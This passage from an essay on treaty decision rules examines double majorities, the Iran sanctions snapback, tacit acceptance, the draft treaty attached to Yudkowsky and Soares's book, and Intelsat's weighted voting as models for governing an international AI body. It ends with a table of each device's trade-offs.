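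The double majority prevents either group from imposing an adjustment on the other. Suppose 150 developing and 50 developed countries vote, which is roughly the split in the membership. The developing countries could reach two thirds by themselves, but they would still need 26 of the developed ones. So no single country can block an adjustment, but 25 developed countries together can.

The Montreal Protocol originally required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy ozone, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties adjusted this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. The treaty allows adjustments by vote, but the parties have always made them by consensus, so it is hard to know how much the voting rule contributed. A government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to compromise, but CFC makers were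 also developing substitutes, which gave them less reason to oppose a phase-out.

An adjustment can't add a new chemical. When the parties wanted to restrict hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced the older chemicals but warm the climate, they needed a full amendment. They agreed on one in 2016, but it binds only countries that ratify it, which the United States did in 2022. An AI treaty with similar rules would be much easier to tighten against dangers its drafters had foreseen than to extend to a new one. Adjustments can also loosen limits. In 2018 the parties used one to permit a few additional uses of one group of chemicals, such as in servicing fire-fighting equipment.

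A double majority can give each member of a group a veto if that group is small. If an AI treaty required a majority of the countries with leading AI developers, and only the United States and China qualified, each would have a veto, because a majority of two countries is both of them.

### A veto turned around

In 2015 the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran as part of a deal to limit the country's nuclear programme. Imposing sanctions normally takes nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto them. Western governments worried that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China would veto the return of the sanctions. The same fear of being unable to restore a rule kept the council's Trustee from loosening one.

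The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal made sure that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the return of sanctions. If a party to the deal complained that Iran was seriously violating it, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue sanctions relief. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to continue the relief. France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four members voted to continue the relief, and a week later only four supported a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deadline by six months. The sanctions returned the following night.

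Both proposals fell far short of nine votes, so nobody had to cast a veto. The relief ended because the default had been changed. Under the usual procedure, either Russia or China alone could have kept the relief in place with a veto.

Under a similar arrangement, the Trustee could safely vote to loosen the council's rule from 5 to 4, because the looser rule would lapse whenever she declined to renew it. A developer's permission to release a type of system could work the same way.

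The arrangement depends heavily on who has the right to make the complaint. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018 and tried to bring the sanctions back in 2020, but most members of the Security Council said the US no longer had the right to do so. In 2025 Iran, Russia and China rejected the European complaint and said that the returned sanctions had no legal force. The power to complain was due to expire on 18 October 2025, which gave the three European governments a reason to use it before then rather than allow more time for talks.

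Even when nobody disputes the procedure, a concession is worth less to whoever receives it if one opponent can cancel it. For example, an AI company would offer less in return for permission to release a model if it could lose that permission at any review.

### Two designs for an international AI body

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone and that governments should stop its development. Article XIV of the draft treaty that accompanies the book would require unanimity for some changes to the treaty and a simple majority for others.

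Any party may propose an amendment to the main text. A third of the parties must support considering it, and it passes only if all of them accept it with no negative votes. Alternatively, the treaty's Executive Council can recommend that the parties adopt a proposal, and the proposal counts as approved unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Under this form of tacit acceptance, governments that do nothing can't block a proposal, but a single objection still can. If each of 100 parties had an independent 1% chance of rejecting a proposal, it would have only a 37% chance of passing. If blocking it took a third of the parties, as at the IMO, it would be almost certain to pass.

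A unanimity rule suits a treaty that starts out strict, because any one government can stop the others from weakening it, but that government can also stop them from closing a gap. The draft treaty deals with this by letting its secretariat change specific definitions and implementation methods with a majority vote of the Executive Council. No single party outside the Council and no minority on it could block such a change, though the secretariat presumably could by declining to make it.

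This majority rule can loosen restrictions as well as tighten them. If the definitions include the amount of computing power above which a restriction applies, a majority of the Council could halve the amount or double it. Doubling it might weaken the treaty more than most amendments would, and no party could veto it. The draft requires unanimity for "fundamental revisions" to the purposes of its articles, so a government that disliked a new definition would argue that it was one. Letting a majority tighten definitions but requiring more votes to loosen them would reduce the risk of weakening the treaty, though governments might then be more reluctant to join. The draft also provides for a review conference every three years, but if the conference agrees on nothing, the text stays as it is.

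Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that an international project to build such AI could learn from a very different model, Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. Members voted in proportion to their investment. The American member, a company called Comsat, began with 61% of the votes.

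Comsat, the largest member, could not make important decisions alone. Such a decision needed the largest member's share of the vote plus 12.5 percentage points, which came to 73.5% at the start. Comsat could block any important decision, and so could the European members if they voted together, because they had 30.5%. In 1973, permanent rules replaced these and capped any one member's vote on the governing board at 40%. An important decision then needed either two thirds of the weighted vote, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, regardless of their weight. A member with 40% could by itself prevent a two-thirds vote, but needed three other governors to block a decision under the second rule.

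Intelsat's founding agreement could be amended by a double majority, meaning two thirds of the governments, provided that they also held two thirds of the investment. Approval by 85% of the governments was also enough, whatever they had invested, so an amendment could pass even if a large investor refused it.

Weighted votes make it easier to create a body, since the country that contributes most is unlikely to join if it can be outvoted on everything. They are less suitable for deciding safety rules, because a country that invests heavily in AI has the most to lose from a delay. Votes based on investment therefore give the Developer its veto and leave the Trustee without one. Intelsat's members mostly had money at stake, and a bad decision about satellites did little harm to anyone else. An AI project could endanger countries that have invested nothing in it and so have no vote.

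The final table lists the devices from this section with the mistake that each makes rarer and the one it makes more likely.

| Device | Mistake it makes rarer | Mistake it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Refusing an emergency rule for fear of being stuck with it | Losing a rule that people still need |
| Measure that is easy to repeal | Doing nothing in an emergency | Using a wasteful measure, and keeping it if it gains defenders |
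| Fewer votes to tighten than to loosen | Leaving a lax rule in place; weakening a good one | Keeping a rule that is stricter than it should be; failing to create the body at all |
| If-then commitment that removes a later veto | Refusing a change that suits only present conditions | Following a plan that no longer fits, or arguing over whether its condition has occurred |
| Tacit acceptance | Losing an agreed change because governments neglect to approve it | Binding governments that paid too little attention; leaving out the objectors |
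| Double majority that binds all parties | Letting one country hold up a change | Imposing a bad change on a minority |
| Veto turned around | Keeping a concession after the reason for it has gone | Ending a useful concession because one member objects |
| Unanimity for the text, majority for definitions | Weakening the treaty's main purposes; using outdated definitions | Leaving gaps in the text; weakening the treaty through its definitions |
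| Votes weighted by investment | Failing to attract the largest contributors | Neglecting risks to countries with few votes or none |
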